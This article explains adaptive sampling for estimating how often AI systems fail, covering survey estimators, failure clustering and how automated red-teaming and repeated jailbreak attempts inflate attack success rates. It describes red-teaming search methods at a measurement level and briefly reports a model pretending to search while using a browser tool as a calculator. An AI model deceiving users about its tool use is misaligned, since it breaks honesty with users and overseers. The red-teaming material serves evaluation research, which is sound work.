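# Adaptive sampling designs for finding clustered failures in AI systems

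## Failure rates, samples and selection probabilities

Adaptive sampling is a family of survey methods in which researchers use the results so far to help decide what to observe next. Statisticians developed it for things that are rare and clustered, such as a bird species that lives in a few patches of a large forest. AI testers have a similar problem. A system that handles almost every request properly may fail on a small set of similar requests, and the quickest way to find more of them is to test requests similar to one that has already failed.

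Suppose a tester tries many prompts on a chatbot before finding one that makes it break its developer's rules. The tester then writes 40 variants of that prompt, and 20 of them also cause failures. The failure rate across these 41 attempts is 51%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often the chatbot fails, because the tester chose 40 of the prompts for their similarity to one that had already caused a failure. Including the earlier, harmless prompts doesn't help much, because the rate would then depend on how many variants the tester wrote.

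Someone repairing the chatbot needs failures, preferably many different ones, and has little reason to care how the tester found them. Deciding whether to release the chatbot also requires knowing the *failure prevalence*, the share of some stated set of inputs on which it fails.

Automated red-teaming serves the repairer first. The term means a program that generates test inputs meant to make an AI system fail, often using earlier results to choose the next ones. Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that one language model could do this to another, and *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) lists the search methods that followed, among them mutating old prompts, revising them over several rounds, and branching out from promising ones while pruning the rest. Amazon (2025), in the technical report on its Nova models, describes a typical loop. Human evaluators supply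 seed prompts, a language model writes more prompts in their likeness, and the ones that trigger a prohibited response become the examples for the next round. Testers usually summarise such a run by its *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks judged to have succeeded. (Judged is the operative word: in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), only 19 of 312 automatically flagged failures survived human checking.)

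### A prevalence needs a population

The *population* is the set of inputs, or the probability distribution over inputs, to which a stated failure rate refers. In the simplest case it is a *prompt bank*, a finite list of $N$ test inputs. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the system fails on input $i$ and 0 if it passes. The number of failing inputs is $\tau = \sum_{i=1}^N y_i$, and the prevalence is $\tau/N$. If a chatbot fails on 100 prompts in a bank of 10,000, its prevalence on that bank is 1%. If someone then adds 1,000 variants of a failing prompt and the chatbot fails on all of them, the prevalence rises to 10% even though the chatbot has not changed.

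Even with a fixed bank, "the failure rate" can mean different things. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and the two need different calculations of uncertainty. A tester who runs the whole bank knows the rate on that bank, up to any randomness in the system's answers, but can only estimate the rate on the wider universe, because a different bank would have given a different number.

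A failure rate also depends on the unit counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so nobody can recover the share of *responses* that were harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

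For a release decision, the natural population is real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate the prevalence of bad replies in that population before release. They drew a uniform sample of user turns from past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad ones. They reported that the sample excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, programmers' direct access, and conversations with attached files, so their estimates describe only the remaining traffic.

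Williams and colleagues compared the uniform sample with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among categories of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold after release, and for which both methods gave a prediction, predictions from the uniform sample had the correct direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. However, one misbehaviour, using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times as common as the uniform sample had predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Selecting inputs at random does not correct for a test environment that distorts the system's behaviour.

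Without some assumption linking the test inputs to real use, the failure rate in testing can be arbitrarily far from the failure rate in use. In Kaur's extreme case, all the failures lie in a region that contains almost none of the test inputs but nearly all of the inputs in real use, so the tests find no failures even though the deployed system fails constantly.

### Random samples and their errors

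Testing a whole population is usually too expensive, so the tester takes a sample. In *simple random sampling*, every possible set of $n$ inputs from the bank has the same chance of selection. The natural estimate of prevalence is then the share of failures in the sample, $\hat p$.

Any single sample may mislead. What a statistician can describe is how the estimate behaves over all the samples that the procedure might have produced. Its *bias* is the difference between its average over those samples and the true value. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from its own average, and the *standard error* is the square root of the variance. For a simple random sample from a bank much larger than $n$,

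$$E[\hat p] = p, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat p) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the true prevalence is 1% and the tester runs 200 tests, the estimate is unbiased and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99/200} \approx 0.0070$, or 0.7 percentage points, about 70% of the prevalence itself. On average, two of the 200 prompts fail. About 13% of such samples contain no failures, and about 5% contain five or more, which would put the estimate at 2.5% or higher. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points would require 9,900 tests.

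Rarer failures require larger samples to find. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a stand-in for private traffic. In a sample of that size, a failure needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Testers are therefore tempted to abandon random sampling as soon as they find one failure. The 40 variants in the opening example yielded 20 failures, whereas 40 random prompts at 1% prevalence would yield 0.4 on average.

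### Unequal chances and inverse weights

A tester can favour inputs that seem likely to cause failures and still estimate prevalence, provided the tester knows each input's *inclusion probability* $\pi_i$, the chance that input $i$ enters the sample under the design. In a simple random sample of $n$ inputs from $N$, this is $n/N$ for every input. Suppose a filter marks 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts in a bank as risky, and the tester draws 100 at random from those and 100 from the other 9,000. Each risky prompt then has an inclusion probability of 1/10, and each of the others has 1/90.

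Suppose 8 of the risky prompts in the sample fail and none of the others do. The raw failure rate is 8 in 200, or 4%. But each risky prompt in the sample stands for 10 in the bank, so the estimated number of failures is $8 \times 10 = 80$, a prevalence of 0.8%. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its inclusion probability corrects for the oversampling of risky prompts. However, the estimate can then depend heavily on a single observation with a small inclusion probability. One failure among the other 100 prompts would have added 90 to the count and raised the estimate from 0.8% to 1.7%. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of skewed sampling, followed by a correction, for failures too rare for their uniform sample.

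Two general formulas put the idea to work. Hansen and Hurwitz published theirs in 1943, for sampling *with replacement*, where the tester makes $n$ separate draws and may draw the same input twice. Let $p_i$ be the probability of picking input $i$ on any one draw. The estimator of the total is

$$\hat\tau_{HH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{y_k}{p_k},$$

with an input counted as often as it comes up. One draw contributes $y_i/p_i$ with probability $p_i$, so its expected value is $\sum_i p_i (y_i/p_i) = \tau$, and an average of $n$ such draws has the same expected value.

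Horvitz and Thompson (1952) work with inclusion probabilities, for sampling with or without replacement, and count each distinct input once:

$$\hat\tau_{HT} = \sum_{i \in s}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $s$ is the set of distinct inputs in the sample. Input $i$ contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes exactly $y_i$. Dividing either estimate by $N$ gives a prevalence. As de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, explain, the importance of the two results was to show that unbiased estimation survives unequal chances, as long as the inclusion probabilities are known and none is zero. A failing input that the design can never reach drops out of the sum, and no weight brings it back.

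*Unequal Probability Sampling*, a set of Penn State course notes, gives an example with three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total. A surveyor makes two draws with replacement, picking the farms with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 on each draw. The probability that neither draw picks Farm 1 is $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so its inclusion probability is 0.51. The inclusion probabilities of Farms 2 and 3 are 0.36 and 0.75.

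| Farms drawn | Probability | Hansen-Hurwitz | Horvitz-Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.09 | 36.67 | 21.57 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.04 | 30.00 | 16.67 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.25 | 50.00 | 33.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 33.33 | 38.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 43.33 | 54.90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 50.00 |
| **Average** | | **42** | **42** |
| **Variance** | | **34.67** | **146.46** |

Both columns average to 42 when each row is weighted by its probability, although no single sample gives 42. The Hansen-Hurwitz column varies less because the draw probabilities happen to be roughly proportional to the harvests, so $y_i/p_i$ is always close to 42. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate falls whenever the surveyor draws the same farm twice, because the repeat adds nothing to the sum.

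That ranking does not carry over to pass-or-fail outcomes. If three prompts replace the farms, with the same draw probabilities, and only prompt 3 fails, the true prevalence is one third. The raw share of failures among the draws averages one half, because half of all draws land on prompt 3. Both weighted estimators average one failure, which is the true total, but Horvitz-Thompson now has the smaller variance, 0.33 against 0.50.

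Both are *design-unbiased*, meaning correct on average over the random draws of the design, whatever the population looks like. In the notation of *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989), if the design selects sample $s$ with probability $p(s \mid y)$ and the estimate from that sample is $t_s$, then $\sum_s t_s\, p(s \mid y)$ must equal the population value for every possible set of outcomes $y$. This property is useful to a tester because it requires no theory of where the failures are. But a design-unbiased estimate from one unlucky sample can still be badly off.

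Designs also need comparing on variance, usually by their *design effect*. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define it as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample of two of the three farms, drawn without replacement, gives a variance of 145.5, so the design effect is 0.24 for the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator and 1.01 for Horvitz-Thompson. Favouring some units can greatly increase the variance if the tester favours the wrong ones. If prompt 2, which has a draw probability of only 0.2, is the one that fails, the estimates are still unbiased but the design effects are 4 and about 3.6.

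Design effects above 1 also arise when a sample contains groups of similar inputs. Kaur applies the standard approximation $1 + (m-1)\rho$ to benchmarks, where $m$ is the average number of prompts written from one template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 tests in the earlier example would then give about as much precision as 105 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 0.7 to nearly 1 percentage point.

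### Where the two survey designs came from

So far we have assumed that the surveyor can work out the selection probabilities. But once a tester starts to follow failures, a prompt's chance of being tested depends on whether the prompts around it fail, which the tester does not know. Survey statisticians encountered this problem in two quite different settings.

Thompson describes field surveys in which observers visit randomly selected sites to count a rare bird. They record nothing at most sites, but where they do find one, the neighbouring sites often hold more. Aerial surveys of polar bears, trawl surveys of fish and estimates of mineral or fossil-fuel reserves show similar patterns. When observers respond by searching the neighbouring sites too, the ordinary estimate of the total is too high on average, as Meeden and Qureshi (2024) note in *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian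 approach*. Thompson's *adaptive cluster sampling* sets the rule for adding neighbours before sampling begins and modifies the Hansen-Hurwitz and Horvitz-Thompson estimators to remove the bias.

The other was the study of hidden populations, such as people who inject drugs or the homeless. Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, calls a population hidden when no list of its members exists and admitting to membership can be dangerous. Screening the general public is hardly practical, since finding 500 members of a group that makes up 1% of a city would take about 50,000 interviews (Salganik and Heckathorn, 2004, *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*). But members know one another, and since the 1950s sociologists had asked interviewees to recruit others. Most statisticians thought such samples useless for estimation, because people with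 many friends are more likely to be recruited and nobody knows the selection probabilities. Heckathorn's *respondent-driven sampling* tries to correct for this by giving less weight to people with more contacts. Researchers have used it on groups from street children to jazz musicians, but Columbia Public Health's overview, *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, reports continuing controversy over how far its estimates can be trusted.

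In Thompson's design, the surveyor divides a map into numbered squares and picks the first ones at random. A tester with a prompt bank can pick the first prompts the same way. In Heckathorn's design, the surveyor has no list and starts with a few people who happen to be within reach. A tester who starts from a few known failures and writes new prompts along the way is closer to the second case.

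## Whether failures cluster and what makes two inputs neighbours

Both survey designs assume that one find makes further finds nearby more likely. Rare birds flock and people know others like themselves, but a computer system's failures need not cluster. The oldest evidence that they often do comes from software testing.

### Failure regions in ordinary software

*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) reviews findings from several groups of software engineers who independently studied which inputs made faulty programs fail. Ammann and Knight scanned the inputs of small missile-control programs and found failure regions that were continuous at the resolution of the scan. Bishop found that the large majority of detected faults produced contiguous regions with sharp edges. White and Cohen studied a common cause, a mistake in the condition that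 decides which branch of a program to run, which sends a whole range of inputs down the wrong branch.

In 1996 Chan and colleagues sorted the regions into three patterns: blocks, strips and points. The review illustrates each with a short faulty program that takes two whole numbers, X and Y. In the table below, two inputs are adjacent if they differ by 1 in either X or Y.

| Pattern | Fault | Inputs that fail | Chance that an input adjacent to a failure also fails |
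|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Wrong formula when X and Y are both between 1 and 9 | A square of 81 | 89% |
| Strip | Branches at Y ≤ 0 instead of Y ≤ 1 | Every input with Y = 1 | 50% |
| Point | Wrong sign when X and Y are both multiples of 4 | Isolated points, about 1 in 16 inputs | 0% |

*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies have found failures to form blocks and strips more often than points. The third program, whose failures are points, fails on about 6% of its inputs, but a tester who tries the inputs one step from a failure finds no others. If neighbours were defined by a step of 4 instead of 1, the failing points with positive X and Y would form one cluster. Whether failures cluster therefore depends on how nearness is defined, and nearness is much harder to define for sentences than for pairs of numbers.

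### Before and after the first failure

Software testers used these findings to search *away* from their earlier tests. If failing inputs lie together, so do passing ones, and testing next to a pass is probably a waste. *Adaptive random testing* therefore spreads tests out. In its basic form, the tester keeps a set $E$ of inputs that have passed, draws a small set $C$ of random candidates (usually 10), and runs the candidate whose nearest pass is farthest away:

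$$t_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \min_{e \in E}\ d(c,e),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two inputs. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 100, and 20 and 70 have passed. If the candidates are 30, 48 and 90, their distances to the nearest pass are 10, 22 and 20, so the tester runs 48. In some of the experiments that Chen and colleagues review, this took half as many tests as random testing to reach the first failure.

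The advice to spread tests out applies until one fails, and the advice to search near failures applies after that, provided that the tester wants more failures of the same kind. Suppose the 81-input block lies in a grid of 10,000 inputs, so that a random input fails with probability 0.81%. If passing tests ruled out half of the grid, the probability in the other half would only double, to 1.6%. But once the tester has hit the block, an adjacent input fails with probability 89%.

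Testers of ordinary software usually chose new tests unlike those that had already failed, as well as unlike those that had passed. They treated similar failures as signs of a single fault, which they needed to find only once. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, argue that language models are different, because several similar failures can show a developer what to change in a prompt. They therefore moved away only from passes. On 46 prompt templates with known correct answers, this change found failures earlier with every distance measure they tried. The gain was small, averaging about 1% on their measure of how early failures appear when they used a distance based on text compression. This is unsurprising, since their rule allows tests near a failure but does not favour them.

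### Error clusters in image and text classifiers

Machine-learning models have no faulty line of code to explain why errors cluster, so researchers have instead grouped errors by features of the input. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, did this for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier got 31% of purses wrong. Among purses with little sign of a buckle, it got 42% wrong, and this group held 64% of all the errors on purses. These figures imply that the group made up 47% of the purses and that the error rate among the rest was 21%. Testing only this group would therefore find about 35% more errors than testing the same number of purses at random. The group is a broad region of raised risk, unlike the solid block of failures in the software example.

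Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, warn that clusters of errors from a validation set (labelled examples held back from training) can be spurious, fitting only a few misclassified examples. The risk is greatest when the set is small or the model is nearly perfect on it. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so a model with 90% accuracy on bananas makes about five mistakes, and any five pictures share some feature, whether or not it caused the errors.

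The remedy is to collect new examples that fit the description of the group and see whether the model fails on those too. Gao and colleagues built AdaVision, a tool that lets a user describe a group in words and then retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion, favouring ones that resemble earlier failures. The groups users found had failure rates two to three times as high as those from an automatic clustering method. Further training on the failures raised accuracy on unseen pictures in the same groups from 72.6% to 91.2%, without lowering overall accuracy on ImageNet. Users also found nearly twice as many failures as they did with a version that lacked both retrieval near earlier failures and other aids, such as suggested topics. Retrieving pictures near earlier failures also turned up more failures in a separate experiment that varied only the retrieval.

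Retraining can also test whether the errors in a cluster share a cause. If they do, training on some of them should fix the others and do less for errors elsewhere. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models on 85% of the errors in one cluster, then measured the gain in accuracy on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They did this for three clusters in each of four datasets.

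| Task | Average gain in the same cluster | Average gain in other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Steering a car from camera images | 87% | 19% |
| Detecting Android malware | 81% | 32% |
| Judging film reviews | 79% | 16% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a distinct fault. The gap is large, but it is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the inputs in a cluster are similar by construction, and training on an example tends to help with similar inputs whether or not the errors share a cause. The gains of 16% to 32% in other clusters also suggest that the causes overlap. Whether failures share a cause matters little to someone choosing where to test next, because a local search only needs similar inputs to fail together. It matters more to researchers who count clusters to count faults, as Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah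 and Briand (2026) do in *CAFD* on the grounds that one fault can cause many failures.

### Evidence from language models

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured whether a prompt's neighbours predict its failures. They collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, from two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and then 150 answers to each in a separate run. Qwen gave no unsafe answer to 4,923 of the prompts in the first run, but it gave at least one to 790 of these (16%) in the second.

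They then ranked those 4,923 prompts by how many of the 20 prompts closest in meaning had failed in the first run. About 37% of the top tenth went on to fail, 2.31 times the average rate. For Gemma, the top tenth failed at 1.82 times the average rate of 3.8%.

Failures cluster by meaning, but only loosely. Most of the top-ranked Qwen prompts produced no unsafe answer in 150 attempts, and about 77% of the hidden failures lay outside the top tenth. For Gemma, ranking the prompts by length alone gave 1.64 times the average, so less of the clustering can be attributed to meaning. Some clustering may also come from the automatic judge, which agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers. A judge that consistently misreads one kind of prompt will create a cluster of false failures.

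Unlike the programs in the software examples, a language model may answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next, so the tester has to decide what counts as a failing prompt. In the experiment, Qwen's share of unsafe answers was about 7.5% in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. A map of the model's failures based on five answers per prompt would therefore look quite different from one based on 150.

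Comparing a search guided by past failures with random testing indirectly tests whether failures cluster, since the search should do better only if past failures help locate new ones. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, ran more than a million tests on safety questions, navigation requests and car controls. Their search altered and recombined the features of inputs that had drawn poor responses. On safety questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a two-hour search found 216 failures on average, compared with 77 for random testing, not counting near-duplicates. The advantage held in most of the 18 configurations, but on BMW's prototype for controlling a car by voice, the search did significantly better for only one of three models.

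The extra failures were also less varied. When Sorokin and colleagues drew equal numbers of failures from each method, those from the guided search covered 50% of the known clusters on safety questions, compared with 65% for random testing.

Maps of failure regions need more care. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) placed prompts on a 25-by-25 grid according to how indirectly they made a request and how much authority they invoked. A search then made 15,000 attempts, keeping the prompt with the most harmful result in each cell. For Llama-3-8B, the search reached 394 cells, of which 370 were above the threshold for harm and formed almost one continuous region. For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of the 227 cells reached were above the threshold, in scattered patches. For GPT-5-Mini, none were.

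The models differ strikingly, but the search method partly explains why the failures look continuous. On Llama-3-8B, the search made an average of 38 attempts per occupied cell, and a single success marks a cell as failing. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, regardless of the prompt's position, about 86% of the cells would be marked and the map would still look like one large region. For the same reason, the share of marked cells does not measure how often prompts in those cells fail.

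### Choosing a neighbourhood for text

The same failures can form different clusters depending on how nearness is defined. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped 1,253 tasks, each failed by at least one leading model, in two ways. Grouping by meaning produced 15 clusters and left 45% of the tasks unclustered. Grouping by which of 18 models had failed produced 16 clusters and left 20% unclustered. Of the clusters based on meaning, 40% contained tasks from more than one benchmark, compared with 81% of those based on failures, some of which combined general-knowledge questions with programming tasks.

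Saban also combined the two kinds of information and tested the resulting clusters by shuffling each model's results among the tasks. The clusters fitted the real data better than any of 1,000 shuffled copies. However, the test reused the original clusters for every shuffle, and clusters fitted to one set of data will nearly always fit it better than a shuffled copy.

In a sampling design, an input's *neighbourhood* is the set of inputs the tester will run next if that input fails. Thompson's adaptive cluster sampling requires neighbourhoods to be fixed in advance and symmetric, meaning that if B is a neighbour of A, then A is a neighbour of B. A tester who finds any failure in a connected group will then find all the others. Some of the usual ways of relating one text to another do not meet both conditions.

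| Two prompts are neighbours if | Symmetric? | Fixed in advance? | Effect on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few edits turn one into the other | Yes | Yes | Joins near-copies, separates paraphrases |
| They share a template | Yes | Yes, once the tester has listed the templates | Splits any fault that affects several templates |
| Their embeddings lie within a set distance | Yes | Yes, if the embedding model stays the same | Joins prompts on one topic, even if the errors differ |
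| A mutation operator turns one into the other | Usually not | Only if the tester lists its outputs first | Varies with the operator and the starting prompt |

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. "Convert 5 miles to km" is one edit away from "Convert 6 miles to km" but dozens away from "How far is five miles in kilometres?", although a model that cannot convert miles will fail on all three. Defining neighbours as prompts that share a template would also group the first two without the third, unless the tester had written the third as a variant of the same template. Templates have the practical advantage that the tester knows exactly how many prompts a failure will add to the test.

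An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings receive similar numbers. It can place all three questions about miles close together. Which prompts count as neighbours also depends on the rule. "Within distance 0.2" is symmetric, but "among the 20 nearest", which Broadwater and Broadwater used for their ranking, is not. On a line with prompts at 0, 1 and 3, the nearest neighbour of 3 is 1, but the nearest neighbour of 1 is 0. Adding prompts to the bank can also change which ones are nearest. A tester can restore symmetry by counting two prompts as neighbours if either is on the other's list, and can prevent the lists from changing by freezing the bank.

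The cut-off then determines the size of the clusters. If failing prompts lie at 0, 1, 2.5 and 6, a cut-off of 1 gives three clusters, a cut-off of 2 gives two, and a cut-off of 4 gives one. With a larger cut-off, the tester also has to run more passing prompts.

The choice of embedding model matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues clustered errors on film reviews and measured how well separated the clusters were with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. The score was 0.91 with embeddings from the language model RoBERTa and 0.16 with those from BERT. They chose the best-scoring method, which is reasonable for sorting errors afterwards. But a tester who chose a neighbourhood that way would be defining it after seeing which inputs failed, rather than in advance.

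No single distance suits every task. Yoon and colleagues scored each method out of 100 on how early it found failures, and random testing scored about 50. On problems about following directions, the compression distance scored 82.6 and an embedding distance 48.7. On sorting descriptions into categories, the compression distance scored 51.9 and the embedding distance 66.6. On recognising geometric shapes, the embedding distance scored 39.1, well below random testing.

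Another weakness of embedding the prompt alone, according to *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is that it groups failures by topic and mixes different kinds of error. ProbeLLM adds a description of the error to each failing prompt before embedding it. This may well give better clusters, but it cannot define a neighbourhood that includes untested prompts, because they have no error to describe. Saban's grouping by which models failed can avoid this problem when the system under test is new, because older models' results on the same prompts are already available.

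Automated red-teaming mostly relies on *mutation operators*, which produce new prompts from old ones. ProbeLLM asks a language model to write variants of a failing question, for example by changing a name or an attribute. Munshi and colleagues used operators that paraphrase a prompt, replace its nouns or combine two earlier prompts, among others. An operator that deletes a word cannot turn the shortened prompt back into the original. A paraphrasing model may write something different each time. When an operator combines two earlier prompts, the possible results depend on which prompts the search has kept, and therefore on which ones failed.

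A tester can still build a valid neighbourhood from mutations by applying a fixed list of changes to every prompt in the bank before sampling, adding all the results to the bank, and counting two prompts as neighbours if one of the changes turns either into the other. Any estimate of prevalence then refers to the enlarged bank.

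## How searching near past failures inflates the measured rate

Once a tester has decided which inputs count as neighbours, the simplest way to use them is in a loop. For each test, the program either draws a fresh input at random from the population, with probability $e$, or picks an input near a past failure, with probability $1-e$. Let $p$ be the prevalence, and let $q$ be the chance that an input near a past failure also fails. After the first failure, each test fails with probability

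$$r = e\,p + (1-e)\,q,$$

and the failure rate over the whole run approaches $r$ as the run gets longer. If $p$ is 1%, $q$ is 50% and $e$ is 20%, then $r$ is 0.2% + 40%, or about 40 times the prevalence.

The tester sets the share of fresh draws, and changing that share changes the measured rate even though the system stays the same.

| Share of fresh draws | Long-run rate if prevalence is 1% | Long-run rate if prevalence is 0.5% |
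|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 25.50% | 25.25% |
| 20% | 40.20% | 40.10% |
| 5% | 47.55% | 47.53% |

The last column shows the effect of repairing half of the failures by removing some clusters entirely and leaving the others intact. Users would encounter half as many failures, but with 20% fresh draws the measured rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

The measured rate also rises with the length of the run. The program has nothing to search near until it finds its first failure, which takes 100 fresh draws on average. If 20% of the tests after that are fresh draws, the measured rate averages about 23% over runs of 200 tests and 36% over runs of 1,000.

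In real searches, the local failure rate falls as the program uses up a cluster, and rises if the program samples more from the neighbourhoods where it has found the most failures. The inflation also depends on how strongly failures cluster, since $r/p = e + (1-e)\,q/p$, and is worst when failures are rare and tightly clustered. With the $q/p$ of 2.31 that Broadwater and Broadwater found for Qwen, and 20% fresh draws, the loop would only about double the measured rate.

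### Keeping the fresh draws separate

If the program labels each test by its origin, the tester can still estimate prevalence from the fresh draws alone. Past failures have no influence on which input a random draw produces, so each fresh draw fails with probability $p$, and the share of failures among them is unbiased. The price is precision. In a run of 1,000 tests with 200 fresh draws, the standard error is the 0.7 percentage points of any random sample of 200, and the other 800 tests do nothing to reduce it. (Adaptive cluster sampling makes use of local tests as well, by working out inclusion probabilities.)

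The tester should decide in advance which tests will count, for instance every fifth one. Suppose the tester instead makes fresh draws until one fails and reports one failure divided by the number of draws. If the true prevalence is 1%, this estimate averages about 4.7%, because an early failure raises it far more than a late one lowers it.

Skipping inputs that the local search has already run makes the measured failure rate too low. Suppose 100 prompts in a bank of 10,000 fail, and the search has run 120 prompts and found 60 of the failures. Only 40 of the remaining 9,880 prompts fail, a rate of about 0.4%, while the rate for the whole bank is 1%. When a fresh draw lands on a prompt that the search has already run, the tester should count the recorded result.

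These corrections apply to estimates of prevalence. A tester who uses local search to estimate the chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure will tend to get too low a figure, because the search keeps returning to known behaviours.

### The same model, different searches

Experiments on real models also show that the number of failures found depends on the search method. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-OSS-20B with several methods under the same query limit. Human experts found 12 confirmed vulnerabilities, fixed templates found 18, an existing automated method found 23, and the team's own adaptive search found 47. The model was the same throughout, so the nearly fourfold difference reflects the search methods.

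In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks on an application that also ran on GPT-4o, and tried each one 50 times. They then picked pairs of attacks that were close in meaning but had very different success rates, and asked a language model to use the contrast to improve the attack generator's instructions. The average success rate rose, although the target had not changed. The gain was smaller when they labelled each attack by a single try, because one try is an unreliable measure of how often an attack succeeds.

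### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. They define that quantity with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

- the success criteria, which define the responses that count as undesirable;
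- the goal distribution, from which the attacker's harmful requests come;
- the conditions, which cover the attacker's method, resources and information.

The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure. Together, these choices define the probability of success to estimate. In practice, the tester approximates the goal distribution with a finite list of requests, and the success criteria with a judge, usually another model.

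Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate fails this condition, however large the trials. The second is *measurement validity*, meaning that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to measure. The 40% from the loop is a reasonable estimate of $r$ but an invalid measurement of prevalence.

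Studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) usually report the share of goals that the attacker achieved at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, reports that the strongest of four families of attack succeeded on 11.5% of 7,826 harmful goals against Opus 4.8. If the attacker had made an average of 20 attempts per goal, stopping at the first success, the success rate per attempt would be about 0.6%.

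### An experiment on repeated attempts

If a goal counts as achieved when any attempt succeeds, the measured rate depends on the number of attempts. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that varying the sampling settings of Llama 2 13B Chat produced a successful attack on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack selected from 392 responses to each request (8 at each of 49 settings), while the established method produced only one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%.

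To separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the attack on the same 100 requests from the MaliciousInstruct collection. This time they drew 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings, about 240,000 responses per model. For each setting they calculated a one-shot rate, the average chance that a single response succeeds, and a best-of-49 rate, the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 responses succeeds.

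On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the model's choice of words is most random. The best-of-49 rate climbed with temperature, so most of the apparent advantage of certain settings came from combining randomness with many attempts. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves mattered more.

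The one-shot and best-of-49 rates can diverge because they depend differently on how success is spread across requests. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. Both rates are then 20%. If instead 16 requests always succeed and each of the other 84 succeeds 5% of the time, the one-shot rate is still about 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is 93%. The experiment showed a similar shift at higher temperatures, where success became less likely for many requests, but more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

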